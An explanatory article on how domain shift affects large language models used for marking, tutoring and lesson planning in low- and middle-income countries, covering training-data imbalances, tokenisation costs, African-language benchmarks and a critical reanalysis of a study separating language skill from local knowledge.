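# Domain shift when language models trained on high-income-country text are used in low-income classrooms

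## What domain shift means in a classroom

Large language models are computer programs that produce text, and companies train them mostly on text written in and about rich countries. Teachers, charities and education ministries in many poorer countries now use these models to mark work, tutor pupils and plan lessons. Domain shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on, and it can lower the model's performance. How much it does so for pupils in low- and middle-income countries (LMICs), if at all, depends on the task, the model and the pupils.

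Henkel, Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Can LLMs Grade Short-Answer Reading Comprehension Questions?*, gave Ghanaian pupils a story about animals caught in a flood and asked why the animals were trying to climb to the treetops. Only 12% of the pupils spoke English at home. One wrote that "the river worth reach the high branches", evidently meaning "won't". Two human markers accepted the answer and a third rejected it. Another pupil wrote only "the flooded tives was splashing around the", and all three markers accepted it. The researchers then gave the answers to GPT-4, the strongest public model of the time. They describe models of its generation as trained predominantly on data from high-income North American countries. Even so, GPT-4 agreed with the reference marks about as closely as the human markers did.

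### How a model comes to mark an answer

A language model computes how likely each possible word, or piece of a word, is to come next in a text. It learns to do this in pretraining, where it predicts each piece of a very large collection of text from the pieces before it, and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers (its parameters) to improve the predictions. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen dataset, such as a few hundred pupils' answers with the marks teachers gave them.

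Prompting does not change the model's parameters. The user gives the model an instruction, the story, the question and the pupil's answer, perhaps with a few marked examples, and the model responds with a mark. Henkel and colleagues prompted GPT-4 this way and did not fine-tune it on Ghanaian answers.

Worries about domain shift in marking began in rich countries, with fine-tuned models. Henkel and colleagues cite the winning entry in a competition to automate marking for the main national school assessment in the United States. The entry reached a quadratic weighted kappa of 0.84 on answers held back from training, but fell below 0.50 on a separate set of answers that the assessment's organisers had built to test how well it generalised. (Quadratic weighted kappa measures agreement between two markers, corrected for chance, and penalises larger disagreements more; 1 is perfect.) So a change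 of question can be enough to reduce agreement, even within the same country.

### Inputs, frequencies and right answers

*A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010) defines a domain as a probability distribution over inputs together with a rule that assigns the correct label to each input. In marking, each input is a pupil's answer, along with the question and the story, and the label is the mark an expert would give. The model learns from the source domain and is used in the target domain. The people who wrote the texts in each domain are the source population and the target population.

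Sometimes only the inputs change, which researchers call covariate shift. For example, a pupil in Accra might write "worth" for "won't", or follow Twi sentence structure in English. The answer deserves the same mark it would in Ohio, but the model's training data contained fewer sentences like it.

The mix of right and wrong answers may also change, which is called prior shift. Suppose an automatic marker wrongly rejects 5% of right answers and wrongly accepts 20% of wrong ones. In a class where 90% of answers are right, its accuracy is 93.5%, and about 2% of the answers it accepts are wrong. The human markers in Ghana judged 703 of 1,068 answers correct, about 66%. With that mix, the same marker's accuracy drops to 89.9%, and about 10% of the answers it accepts are wrong. It treats any given answer the same way as before, but it would be a good deal less useful to a teacher looking for the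 pupils who have not understood.

Concept shift is a change in what counts as right. A child in Boston who is asked to name the seasons should give four, while a child in Tamale should give two, the rainy and the dry. Marking conventions can differ in the same way. Markers in the Ghana study were told to ignore minor spelling and grammar mistakes, but a model fine-tuned on marks from a test of written English would have learned to penalise them. More text by Ghanaian children would not correct this, because the disagreement is about what mark the same text should get.

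### The standard bound, and how far it applies

Ben-David and colleagues also proved a limit on how badly a classifier can do in a new domain. Leaving out a term for the uncertainty of finite samples, it reads:

target error ≤ source error + ½ × divergence + λ

Source error is how often the classifier is wrong on the kind of data it learned from. The divergence measures how much the inputs of the two domains differ. Any two classifiers from the family under consideration will disagree at some rate on source inputs and at some rate on target inputs, and the divergence is twice the largest gap between those rates for any pair. Unmarked answers are enough to estimate it. Roughly, one trains a classifier on answers from both places to guess where each came from, and the better it guesses, the larger the divergence.

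The last term, λ, is the lowest joint error (source error plus target error) that any single classifier can achieve. It reflects conflicts between the domains over the right answer. If a tenth of the questions in both domains are like the one about seasons, with identical wording but different correct answers, any single classifier must get each of them wrong in one domain or the other, so λ cannot fall below 0.10. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) stresses that reducing the divergence to zero may therefore still not be enough. Tian (2024), in *Lecture 2*, sets out a variant of the bound in which the change in inputs and the change in the labelling rule are separate terms. One remedy is to tell the model which country the pupil is in. The two seasons questions then become different inputs, and one classifier can answer both correctly, provided it has learned the Ghanaian answer.

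With a source error of 5%, a divergence of 0.2 and λ of 0.04, the target error can be at most 19%, but it may be lower. For example, Ghanaian answers may be very easy to tell from American ones by their spelling or the names in them, while those features have no bearing on the mark. The upper bound is then high, but the actual error may be low. GPT-4's performance in Ghana is consistent with the theorem but does not follow from it.

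The bound may also not describe language models. It concerns a classifier that learns from labelled examples to sort inputs into two classes. A pretrained model has learned to continue text and marks answers when prompted, so there may be no set of marked answers on which to measure its source error. The guarantee also depends on the family of classifiers being simple relative to the sample size, which is hardly true of a network with billions of parameters.

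More important, the theorem treats source and target as separate, but pretraining collections take in nearly everything developers can find. That includes Ghanaian newspapers, so the source contains a little target text. Ben-David and colleagues also analyse training on a mixture, with weight α on target data and the rest on source data. The gap between the error that training minimises and the error on the target is then at most (1 − α) times the sum of half the divergence and λ. In pretraining, α is roughly the target's share of the text, unless developers deliberately repeat some of it. If that share is 0.1%, the bound is still 99.9% of what it would be with no target text, so thin coverage barely lowers it.

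Thin coverage in the training data probably matters a great deal for some tasks and very little for others. A model can interpret a misspelled English sentence by drawing on all the English in its training data, including the misspellings of American children. But a fact from a Ghanaian social studies textbook may appear on only a handful of pages, and more text about the United States will not supply it.

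### What an average conceals

Groups that are rare in a model's training data are often rare in its test data too, and then the overall score hides how poorly the model works for them. For example, a hypothetical model that is 95% accurate for 98% of its users and 60% accurate for the other 2% has an overall accuracy of 0.98 × 95 + 0.02 × 60, or 94.3%. The smaller group's error rate is eight times as high (40% against 5%), yet raising its accuracy to 95% would increase overall accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points.

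Overall accuracy can even rise while accuracy for the minority falls. If an update raises the majority's accuracy to 96% and lowers the minority's to 40%, overall accuracy rises to 94.9%, and a developer watching only that number would release the update. Breaking down ordinary test results by group does not help much either, because a random sample of 1,000 users would contain about 20 from the minority, too few to estimate their accuracy to better than about 20 percentage points either way.

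A test given only to the small group has the opposite weakness. It shows how well the model does there, but attributing a low score to domain shift also requires the same model's score on a comparable task in the source population. The Ghana study compared GPT-4 with human markers but had no matched group of North American pupils, so it is better evidence about whether the marks are good enough than about domain shift.

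### How the classroom differs

Language is the most obvious difference. Many languages of instruction in Africa and South Asia are low-resource, meaning that there is little digital text to train on, however many people speak them. Dialects add to the difficulty. *Exploring AI's Disruptive Promise for Education Systems in Low- and Middle-Income Countries* (Srinivasan and Twinomugisha, 2025), a World Bank case study of India and Nigeria, reports that the EkStep Foundation, an Indian non-profit, has to handle Tamil as people speak it in Chennai, Madurai, Kanyakumari and Pondicherry. Hausa also varies from one Nigerian state to another.

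Local facts and the syllabus affect which answer is correct. A word problem about snow ploughs is only odd in Kano, but a history answer pitched at the wrong grade, or in terms the national examination does not use, can lose a pupil marks. Adam and Lester (2025) warn in *How Is AI Upgrading Teachers' Roles in Low- and Middle-Income Countries?* that lesson material from a general-purpose chatbot may not match national curricula and examinations, especially when it draws on sources from high-income countries. They present this as a risk and do not measure how often it happens.

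Learners can differ too. The Ghana study used a story from an international test for fourth graders, but its pupils were 9 to 18 years old, with an average age of 13. Some children in LMICs can fluently sound out a text in a language they barely understand, which Henkel and colleagues note would be uncommon in well-resourced schools where everyone speaks one language. A model that infers age or ability from the quality of a pupil's English could easily misjudge such children. Research offers little guidance on young learners in any country. Of the 133 studies in *A Meta-Analysis of LLM Effects on Students across Qualification, Socialisation, and Subjectification* (2025), 81% took place in higher education and 6% in primary schools.

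When pupils speak instead of typing, the audio is also a source of domain shift. Many speech recognisers were trained on clean recordings of adults, which are quite unlike recordings made on a cheap phone in a room of sixty children. Any errors in the transcript then become part of the language model's input.

The last difference is in the model rather than the data. Many schools cannot run, or reliably reach, the model that the researchers tested. Nearly every Nigerian whom Srinivasan and Twinomugisha interviewed mentioned unreliable electricity. EkStep builds models of 40 to 50 megabytes that work offline on basic devices. At one byte per parameter, that is about 50 million parameters, a tiny fraction of the size of large commercial models. EkStep's models may do well at the narrow jobs they are intended for, such as checking reading fluency, but a good result for GPT-4 is not evidence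 of how well a model that small will perform.

### Which countries the evidence comes from

Most of the classrooms in this research are not in countries that the World Bank classes as "low-income". The Bank sorts countries each July by gross national income per person. For the year to June 2027, according to Our World in Data's *World Bank income groups* (2026), low-income countries are those at $1,175 or less, lower-middle-income countries run from $1,176 to $4,635, and high-income countries are above $14,375. Low- and middle-income countries (LMICs) are all those below the high-income group. The World Bank's *Who moves up and why?* (2026) reports that only 11% of economies are now low-income.

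The July 2026 list in *World Bank Economy Classification by Country* (2026) classifies Ghana, Nigeria, Kenya, Tanzania, India, Nepal and Senegal as lower-middle-income, and Sierra Leone, Rwanda, Uganda, Malawi and Ethiopia as low-income. These labels are based on a country's average income, so they are a poor guide to any particular school. One Indian trial, for example, took place in low-income and government schools in Delhi. A country's label can also change for reasons unrelated to its schools. Togo left the low-income group in 2026 chiefly because a census cut its estimated population by 11.7%, which raised its income per head.

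Most studies of language models in LMIC schools come from lower-middle-income countries, and few come from low-income ones. Srinivasan and Twinomugisha single out four trials of AI in schools, in Ghana, Nigeria, India and Brazil, the last of which is an upper-middle-income country. *AI for social good*, from J-PAL, a research network that specialises in randomised trials of anti-poverty programmes, points to early studies of AI tutors in Nigeria, Ghana and Canada, and to others under way in Jordan and the Philippines. Jordan and the Philippines both moved up to upper-middle income in July 2026. Neither list includes a low-income country. Srinivasan and Twinomugisha held their own interviews in India and Nigeria mainly in cities and their outskirts, so they could learn least about the rural schools with the weakest power and connectivity.

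## How training data comes to favour high-income countries

Companies that build the leading proprietary models no longer publish the mix of text they train on (Oyemike, Akpan and Hervé-Berdys, 2025, *Alignment Debt*). Nobody outside these companies can say how much Swahili text or how many Nepali textbooks a current commercial model was trained on. Outsiders rely on proxies, mainly public crawls of the web and the open datasets that researchers build from them. These proxies miss the books that companies license and the synthetic text they generate.

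### Who publishes, and in which language

Government policy partly explains why widely spoken languages can be low-resource. *Where Are We?* (Adebara, Toyin and colleagues, 2025) describes how this works in Africa. Nigeria's official language is English, and the state recognises three of the country's 512 indigenous languages, at regional level only. Ghana recognises ten of 73. Schools that teach in an African language mostly do so in the early years, and newspapers and government documents appear mainly in English, French or Portuguese. The African Union counts Swahili among its official languages but publishes its website and documents in English and French.

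When little text in a language is online, a few publishers can supply a large part of it. In FineWeb-2, a large open collection of non-English web text, state media account for 7.0% of the Hausa pages, according to *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026). State media publish much more in Russian and Chinese, but account for only 1.0% and 0.2% of the pages in those languages because there is so much other web content. A model may therefore learn a good deal of its Hausa from news articles, which are quite unlike what a nine-year-old writes.

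The language of a text does not reliably show which country its writer is in. English pages include Indian exam forums, and some French pages come from Senegal. Web addresses do not always show this either, since Common Crawl, the non-profit behind the most widely used public crawl, can assign a national domain to a continent but not a .com or .net. Text about poorer countries also appears to be scarce in any language. Oyemike and colleagues cite mapping studies of Wikipedia in which a large share of the articles tied to a place are about North America and Western Europe, while much of Africa is sparsely covered.

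### What web crawls collect

The Common Crawl archive for November 2026 holds 2.2 billion pages. A program called CLD2, which can recognise 160 languages, labels each page by its main language. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) compares each language's resulting share of pages for March 2026 with its number of first- and second-language speakers combined. The last column below gives pages per speaker, calculated by applying those March shares to a crawl of 2.2 billion pages.

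| Language | Speakers (millions) | Share of pages (%) | Pages per 1,000 speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Icelandic | 0.37 | 0.038 | 2,300 |
| English | over 1,500 | 41.06 | 600 |
| Nepali | 32 | 0.053 | 36 |
| Tamil | 85 | 0.049 | 13 |
| Khmer | 17 | 0.009 | 12 |
| Kinyarwanda | 13 | 0.003 | 5 |
| Assamese | 23.6 | 0.004 | 4 |
| Tagalog | 80 | 0.010 | 3 |
| Tigrinya | 10 | 0.001 | 2 |

Icelandic has nearly as many web pages as Tamil, though it has less than a two-hundredth as many speakers. The smallest figures are rough because the language detector, CLD2, probably undercounts languages in non-Latin scripts, such as Khmer, Assamese and Tigrinya. Tagalog's count is low partly because Filipinos write much of their web content in English.

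Swahili and Hausa are not among the 30 languages in *M-GATE*. The January 2026 crawl contained about 294,000 Swahili pages, which would be roughly 0.013% of a crawl the size of November's. The 29 African languages that the software detected that month together made up 0.057% of pages, a record. Hausa and Swahili each appear on less than 0.1% of websites, according to W3Techs' *Usage of Hausa as content language broken down by top level domains* (2026) and its matching page for Swahili. *The Annotation Bottleneck in Persian Text NLP* (2026) points out that websites, pages and tokens (the pieces of text a model processes) are different units. For example, English accounted for 49.6% of websites but 40.6% of crawled pages in July 2026.

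English's share grows further when people turn web crawls into datasets. *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026) reports that English makes up 57.4% of the dataset volume on Hugging Face, the main public repository for such datasets. Multilingual datasets that include English add another 29.8%. The paper estimates that English speakers make up 18.5% of the world's population.

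Common Crawl describes English as over-represented. Since December 2024 it has invited speakers of other languages to submit web addresses for it to collect. These submissions can add pages the crawler had missed, but not textbooks that no one has put online.

### What the filters discard

Much of a raw web crawl is menus, advertising and spam. Developers usually sort the pages by language and then remove those that look like poor text. Software still identifies many languages badly on web pages, according to *CommonLID* (2026), a benchmark of web text that volunteers labelled in 109 languages. If the software mistakes a Luganda page for another language, the page is left out of the Luganda collection.

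Rules for filtering out poor text can also remove a lot of what schools produce. The clean version of *MADLAD 400*, a web dataset covering more than 400 languages, excludes any document that has fewer than five sentences or in which more than 20% of the sentences are "questionable". A sentence is questionable if, for instance, its language differs from the document's, it has fewer than 20 characters, or digits and certain symbols make up more than a fifth of it.

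Suppose a teacher in Kano posts a ten-sentence lesson in Hausa, with three of the sentences in English. The filtering rules count those three as questionable, which is enough to remove the page. They also remove a worksheet of sums, because five of the ten characters in "7 + 5 = 12" are digits or plus signs. The same rules remove English worksheets, but many others remain. At the shares above, Kinyarwanda has about 66,000 pages in the whole crawl, and losing its arithmetic pages could leave almost no examples of how teachers explain sums in it.

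African languages make up less than 0.5% of the more than four billion documents in the non-English dataset FineWeb-2, while Russian makes up 13.3%. These figures come from *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026), a study by Masakhane, a network of researchers on African languages. A dataset can cover many languages but contain little text in most of them. *DCAD-2000* (Shen, Lai and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset that covers 2,282 languages and classes 155 of them as high- or medium-resource.

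### How the tokeniser splits words

Before a model processes any text, a program called a tokeniser cuts it into tokens. Developers usually build the tokeniser's vocabulary by starting from single characters or bytes and repeatedly merging the pairs that occur together most often in a sample of text. If the sample is mostly English, common English words become single tokens while words in other languages stay in several pieces, and users cannot change this afterwards.

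In *The African Language Tax*, Somide (2026) ran 11 tokenisers on professional translations of the same sentences. GPT-5's tokeniser used 1.22 tokens per word for English, 1.64 for Hausa, 1.87 for Swahili, 2.26 for Yoruba and 8.97 for Amharic, which has its own script. The table applies these ratios to a 4,000-word textbook chapter, at the price Somide uses ($2.50 per million input tokens) and with a context window (the most text a model can take in at once) of 128,000 tokens.

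| Language of the chapter | Tokens | Cost of reading it once | Whole chapters that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4,880 | 1.2 cents | 26 |
| Swahili | 7,480 | 1.9 cents | 17 |
| Amharic | 35,880 | 9.0 cents | 3 |

A few cents per chapter add up to a considerable cost for a ministry with a million pupils. The model also generates text one token at a time, so 100 words of feedback in Amharic take about seven times as long to produce as 100 words in English.

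The ratios compare tokens per word, although Somide presents them as comparing the tokens needed to express the same meaning. Languages differ in how many words they need. "I will read it" is one word in Swahili, *nitakisoma*. If the Swahili version of the English chapter ran to 3,400 words instead of 4,000, it would take 6,358 tokens, which is 1.3 times the English figure rather than 1.5. For the same sentence, languages that build long words probably need fewer extra tokens than the published ratios suggest.

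Developers can reduce the number of tokens needed per word. The tokeniser of Gemma 4, an open-weight model family from Google, has a larger vocabulary and needs 3.04 tokens per Amharic word, about a third as many as GPT-5's. Tokenisation also makes token counts a misleading measure of how much of each language is in the training data, because a training set with equal numbers of English and Amharic tokens would contain far fewer Amharic words.

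### Whose preferences shape the later stages

After pretraining, developers train models on human preferences. People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and developers then train the main model to give answers with high predicted ratings. The comparisons contain far less text than the pretraining data, but they affect how the model answers everyone.

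The review *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) reports that models trained on preference data lean towards the opinions of Western, educated and wealthy people. It also reports that these data concentrate on common topics, so models learn to hedge or reply generically to obscure questions. Such training can also favour American English. People use AI less where low-resource languages dominate, so developers have fewer of their conversations to learn from.

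The research on opinions relies on surveys of public attitudes, so it does not show how much worse lesson plans or marking become. But of 385 AI users in Kenya and Nigeria whose answers Oyemike and colleagues could classify, 51.9% described cultural or linguistic problems, such as a system misrecognising their accent or defaulting to Western norms. The survey had no comparison group in a high-income country, where some users would presumably report similar problems.

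### From a small share to weak performance

Each time a fact appears in the training text, training slightly adjusts the model's parameters towards it. On average, the total adjustment is proportional to how often the fact appears, as Badhe and colleagues explain. A fact on 100,000 pages gets about 10,000 times the total adjustment of a fact on ten, and updates from other text can overwrite the rarer fact between appearances. The model can still reduce its overall error by learning what is typical. If asked which crop a particular Ghanaian district is known for, it may give a fluent answer that names a common crop.

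A model may not produce a fact even when it has partly learned it. Many systems choose each token only from the most probable candidates, which may not include the right answer to a rare question. Larger models retain more rare facts, so ten pages on a topic can be enough for a large model but too few for a smaller one.

Rare word forms cause a similar problem. A Swahili verb takes prefixes for its subject, tense and object, which gives it hundreds of possible forms, and many of them will appear once or not at all in a small collection. The model then has to generalise from other verbs or from related languages, and how well this works depends on which related languages it can draw on. Among the Nigerian languages in *NaijaFacts* (2026), Nigerian Pidgin has the fewest Wikipedia articles, but models lose the least accuracy on it because so much of it can be understood from English. Accuracy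 also depends on how people write a language. Badhe and colleagues cite work in which models did worse on messages in Indian languages typed in Latin letters, as people commonly type them, than on the same languages in their own scripts.

### Data volume and test scores

Burkert and colleagues tested more than 50 models and found that, across 29 languages, translation quality rose with the logarithm of a language's share of the crawl, with a correlation of 0.86. Each tenfold increase in share therefore went with a similar gain in quality. Each model translated English sentences into a language and back, and a panel of three language models compared the result with the original.

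According to Shikwambane (2026), in *How Well Do Large Language Models Understand Your Home Language?*, AfroBench is the broadest comparison of models on ordinary tasks in African languages, covering 64 languages, 15 tasks and 22 datasets. It includes IrokoBench, a set of three translated tests: AfriMMLU (multiple-choice knowledge questions), AfriMGSM (mathematical word problems) and AfriXNLI (judging whether one sentence follows from another). GPT-4o's average score on the three was 74.4% in Swahili, 69.1% in Hausa, 63.6% in Yoruba, 59.3% in Amharic, 41.6% in Twi and 37.0% in Wolof.

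Azime and colleagues tested models on AfroBench-Lite, a smaller version of AfroBench with seven tasks in 14 African languages. GPT-4.1 averaged 81.0 in English and 67.0 in the African languages. Gemma 3, an open-weight model with 27 billion parameters, scored nearly as high in English (79.5) but about 14 points lower than GPT-4.1 in the African languages (52.6). The gap between English and the African languages also varied by task. GPT-4.1 scored about three points lower in the African languages when sorting requests by what the user wanted (84.4 against 87.8) and more than 22 points lower in mathematics (59.9 against 82.4).

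They also ranked the 14 languages by their volume of text in FineWeb-2 and by GPT-4o's score relative to English. The rank correlation was 0.85 for topic classification and 0.64 for translation, where 1 would mean identical orderings. They urge caution because there are so few languages. By the usual approximation, the true figure could be from about 0.6 to 0.95 for topic classification and 0.2 to 0.9 for translation.

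Adebara and colleagues' Sahara benchmark covers 517 African languages, but it tests most of them only on language identification. No other task covers more than 29 languages. GPT-4o identified the language correctly 20.6% of the time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 13.3%. Adebara and colleagues conclude that language policy shapes model performance by affecting how much data is available. This mechanism is plausible, but the benchmark measures scores and counts datasets, and does not separate the effect of policy from the effects of other differences between languages.

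These models date from 2024 and 2025. In June 2026, Anthropic's *Multilingual support* listed results for five newer Claude models on a general-knowledge test that professional translators had put into 14 languages. The models scored 90.4% to 95.7% of their own English scores in Bengali, 78.3% to 91.1% in Swahili, and 52.7% to 80.3% in Yoruba.

### How far the data explain the scores

Languages with little text also tend to have poorer tests. Azime and colleagues attribute Yoruba's low translation scores to known faults in FLORES, the collection of translated sentences used in that test. The topic test also uses FLORES sentences, so any such faults affect both correlations. If translators made more mistakes in languages with fewer trained translators, scores would rise with data volume even for a model that knew every language perfectly.

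Some flaws instead make the gap look smaller than it is. *Lugha-Llama* (2025) notes that AfriMMLU and AfriMGSM come with instructions only in English, and that numerals and names look much the same in every translation. A model can sometimes use these to guess the answer without understanding the question.

Scoring methods can matter more than language. Llama 4 scored 11.2% on the AfroBench-Lite knowledge questions in English and 15.8% in the African languages. Random guessing among four options would score 25%, so the low scores probably came from the format of its answers. GPT-4o averages about 52% on AfriMGSM across the 15 African languages for which Somide collected AfroBench results, but only 17% on the same test in Sahara, which used different prompts and a sample of the questions. That 35-point difference is larger than most of the gaps between languages.

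Language family is another possible explanation, since eight of the 14 languages in AfroBench-Lite are Bantu and a model can carry knowledge from one to another. It cannot be the whole explanation, because Swahili and Lingala are both Bantu, yet GPT-4o averages 74.4% in Swahili and 45.2% in Lingala on the three IrokoBench tests. The Lingala average is suspect, however, because GPT-4o answered 60.8% of the Lingala knowledge questions correctly but only 32.7% of the inference questions, about what guessing among three options would give. A fault in the Lingala inference test would explain the low inference score better than a lack of Lingala text.

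The evidence on tokenisation conflicts. *The Token Tax* (2025) found that more tokens per word was associated with lower AfriMMLU accuracy in all 50 regressions (ten models, five subjects), 24 of which were statistically significant. The paper acknowledges that languages with little training text also tend to split into more tokens, so the two effects are hard to separate. Somide found almost no correlation (0.04) between the token ratio and GPT-4o's accuracy across 15 languages, and took this to refute the idea that languages needing more tokens get worse answers. With 15 languages, though, a correlation has to exceed about 0.5 to reach significance, so the test could easily have missed a moderate effect. Still, Wolof splits into few tokens and has the lowest accuracy of the 15, while Amharic splits into the most and scores near the middle, which suggests that tokenisation is not the main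 cause of low scores.

A model's score in a language also depends on more than that language's share of the web. Burkert and colleagues found that the penalty for low-resource languages shrank with successive model releases, even though those languages are still a tiny part of the web. Newer models may learn more from the same few pages, or their developers may have found or generated more text. Outsiders cannot tell which unless developers publish their data mixtures.

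## Telling weak language skills from missing local knowledge

Suppose a pupil in Ibadan asks a chatbot, in Yoruba, how many children the average Nigerian woman has, and it gives the wrong number. The model may have learned the right figure but failed to retrieve it from a question in Yoruba, in which case translating the question into English would help. Or it may never have learned the figure, in which case translation won't help and someone has to supply a survey report that contains it. A test marks both failures as wrong answers, so a ministry that looks only at the score may pay for the wrong remedy.

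Tests such as AfriMMLU cannot separate weak language skills from missing local knowledge, because they consist of general questions translated into African languages, few of them about Africa. To separate the two, a researcher has to vary the language of a question and the country it is about independently. The language effect is the accuracy a model loses when the same question is translated from English into a less well represented language. The knowledge effect is the accuracy it loses because it does not have the fact in any language. A researcher can estimate this by comparing the model's accuracy on the same English questions about Nigeria and about a better documented country.

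### One hundred questions about three countries

*NaijaFacts* applies this design to 100 questions about official statistics, mostly on population and health. Native speakers and statisticians at Obafemi Awolowo University in Nigeria wrote the questions in Yoruba, Igbo, Hausa and Nigerian Pidgin, then translated them into English. The researchers also adapted the questions to the United Kingdom and the United States, using a local equivalent where a direct substitution would have sounded odd, and took the answers from each country's official figures. With five languages and three countries, there are 1,500 items per model.

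One question asks for the age range of the women interviewed in the 2024 Nigeria Demographic and Health Survey (15 to 49). All eight models in the study answered it correctly in English, seven did in Pidgin, six in Hausa, five in Igbo and four in Yoruba. Accuracy over the whole set, averaged across the eight models, fell in the same order:

| Language of the question | About the US (%) | About the UK (%) | About Nigeria (%) |
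|---|---|---|---|
| English | 50.2 | 49.2 | 20.1 |
| Nigerian Pidgin | 44.2 | 44.9 | 17.5 |
| Hausa | 35.1 | 35.2 | 15.1 |
| Igbo | 33.5 | 34.2 | 13.2 |
| Yoruba | 26.6 | 27.5 | 11.2 |

The models do equally well on the UK and the US, although far more web pages are about the US than the UK. The researchers infer that the amount written about a country online cannot explain why the models do worse on Nigeria. This inference is too strong, because the UK and the US may both have enough coverage that extra pages no longer help, while Nigeria does not.

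### Dividing the gap

In English, scores fall about 30 points (from 50% to 20%) when the topic changes from the UK and US to Nigeria. They fall another 9 points when the language then changes from English to Yoruba. From these figures, *NaijaFacts* concludes that the knowledge effect is more than three times as large as the language effect.

But the ratio depends on which step comes first. If the language changes first, accuracy on the UK and US falls from 50% to 27%, a loss of 23 points, and switching to Nigeria then loses another 16. The total is still 39 points, but language now accounts for most of it. Since neither order is more correct, we can average them, which assigns about 23 points to knowledge and 16 to language. Knowledge still accounts for more of the loss, but by much less than three to one.

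The two orders give different results because switching to Yoruba can only remove answers that a model gets right in English. The switch reduces the models' correct answers by a nearly constant proportion: 44% for questions about Nigeria, 44% for the UK and 47% for the US. A reduction of that size removes 22 to 24 points from a score of 50%, but only 9 from a score of 20%. The language effect would therefore grow if models learned more about Nigeria. If developers raised the English score on Nigerian questions to 50% and changed nothing else, the expected Yoruba score would be about 28%, and the gap between the two languages would widen from 9 points to 22.

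The averages also combine very different models. Six are large general-purpose systems from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Moonshot, Alibaba and Mistral, and the last two in the table are small models adapted to African languages. These are their scores on the Nigerian questions:

| Model | English (%) | Pidgin (%) | Hausa (%) | Igbo (%) | Yoruba (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 28 | 26 | 29 | 31 | 22 |
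| Claude Opus 5 | 28 | 26 | 21 | 25 | 24 |
| Grok 4.6 | 29 | 23 | 25 | 25 | 19 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 15 | 17 | 13 | 9 | 5 |
| Qwen3 | 18 | 16 | 8 | 8 | 5 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 17 | 14 | 7 | 2 | 2 |
| N-ATLaS | 15 | 11 | 12 | 6 | 8 |
| AfroLlama-V1 | 11 | 7 | 6 | 0 | 5 |

The top three models score 66% to 79% on the UK and US questions in English. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 do nearly as well when asked in a Nigerian language, with changes ranging from 6 points worse to 3 points better. Qwen3 and Mistral Large 3 lose 28 to 32 points, about two-thirds of their English scores. The strongest models' deficit therefore comes almost entirely from missing local knowledge. A school that can only run or afford a weaker model has to deal with weak language skills as well as missing local knowledge.

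### Missing facts and facts that models fail to recall

A model might understand a Yoruba question and know the answer, but be unable to write it in Yoruba. *NaijaFacts* tested this by keeping the questions in the Nigerian languages and asking for the answers in English. Average accuracy hardly changed, rising by 0.5 points for Pidgin and 1.9 for Yoruba, and falling by 0.9 for Hausa and 0.2 for Igbo. The paper concludes that a model that gets a Nigerian fact wrong in Yoruba does not know the fact.

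The test supports a narrower conclusion, because 89 of the 100 Nigerian answers are numbers, which look much the same in any language. The models therefore had little difficulty expressing the answers that the test could remove. They also store some of the facts they miss in Yoruba, since they answer 20% of the questions correctly in English and only 11% in Yoruba. That loss must arise when the model processes the Yoruba question or uses it to retrieve the fact.

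A model may have stored even a fact that it gets wrong in English. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They first gave each model the original passage, cut off just before the fact, and counted the fact as stored if the model could supply it. Then they asked about the fact directly, in several phrasings. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95% to 98% of the facts but could not recall 25% to 33% of them without reasoning step by step. Across models, reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the stored facts that they could not recall directly.

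NaijaFacts ran no such completion test, so the model may have stored some of the Nigerian figures counted as absent. It has probably stored few of them, since developers tend to favour Wikipedia when choosing training text and most of these figures are in the tables of one long PDF report. The distinction affects the cost of a fix, because reasoning or a better prompt can recover a stored fact but cannot supply one the model never learned.

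### The two models adapted to Nigerian languages

N-ATLaS and AfroLlama-V1 are 8-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama 3, fine-tuned on African languages. Both score far below the three strongest models on Nigerian facts, although N-ATLaS does better than Mistral Large 3 in Hausa, Igbo and Yoruba. Both are about half as accurate in Yoruba as in English, as are the large models on average. N-ATLaS had roughly 200,000 training examples in each of Hausa, Igbo and Yoruba, yet scored 12% in Hausa and 6% in Igbo. With 100 questions per language, that difference could easily be chance. AfroLlama-V1 scored zero in Igbo, probably because it had no Igbo training.

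*NaijaFacts* concludes that adapting a model to Nigerian languages does not supply Nigerian knowledge. The result is consistent with that conclusion but cannot establish it, because the researchers did not test the original Llama 3, so the amount of knowledge the adaptation added is unknown. Comparing the adapted model with the large models cannot show this either, because the large models have 30 to 100 times as many parameters.

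### Weaknesses of the design

The Nigerian questions are not fully independent, because 81 of the answers come from the report of the 2024 survey, and a model that had learned its tables could answer most of them. If all 100 questions were independent, a model that scored 28% would have a standard error of 4.5 points, which gives a 95% interval from about 19% to 37%. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) shows that on one popular reading test, allowing for questions that share a source made the standard error three times as large. The same increase here would widen the interval to between 2% and 54%. All eight models do better on the UK and US than on Nigeria, but they answered the same questions, so their agreement is weaker evidence than eight separate tests would be.

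That report also came out in 2025, after Meta had released Llama 3, so it cannot have been in the two adapted models' pretraining data. The researchers reject out-of-date training as an explanation because scores are no better on items about the 2006 census (9.2%), though there are only three such items.

Some of the foreign answers may also be easier to guess. Eight UK items and nine US items concern water and sanitation, where the figure for a rich country is often close to 100%. If models guessed all of these correctly and missed the Nigerian equivalents, that alone would produce 8 or 9 points of the 30-point gap.

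The effect of language is also hard to measure when scores are near zero. Across all languages, the models answered only 8.6% of the items from the 2024 survey correctly, so weak language skills could not lower scores much. They answered 59.8% correctly on eleven items about the statistical system, such as what the abbreviation TFR stands for. Those eleven items account for more than two-fifths of all the correct answers about Nigeria, so the 9-point language effect depends heavily on a few questions about terms.

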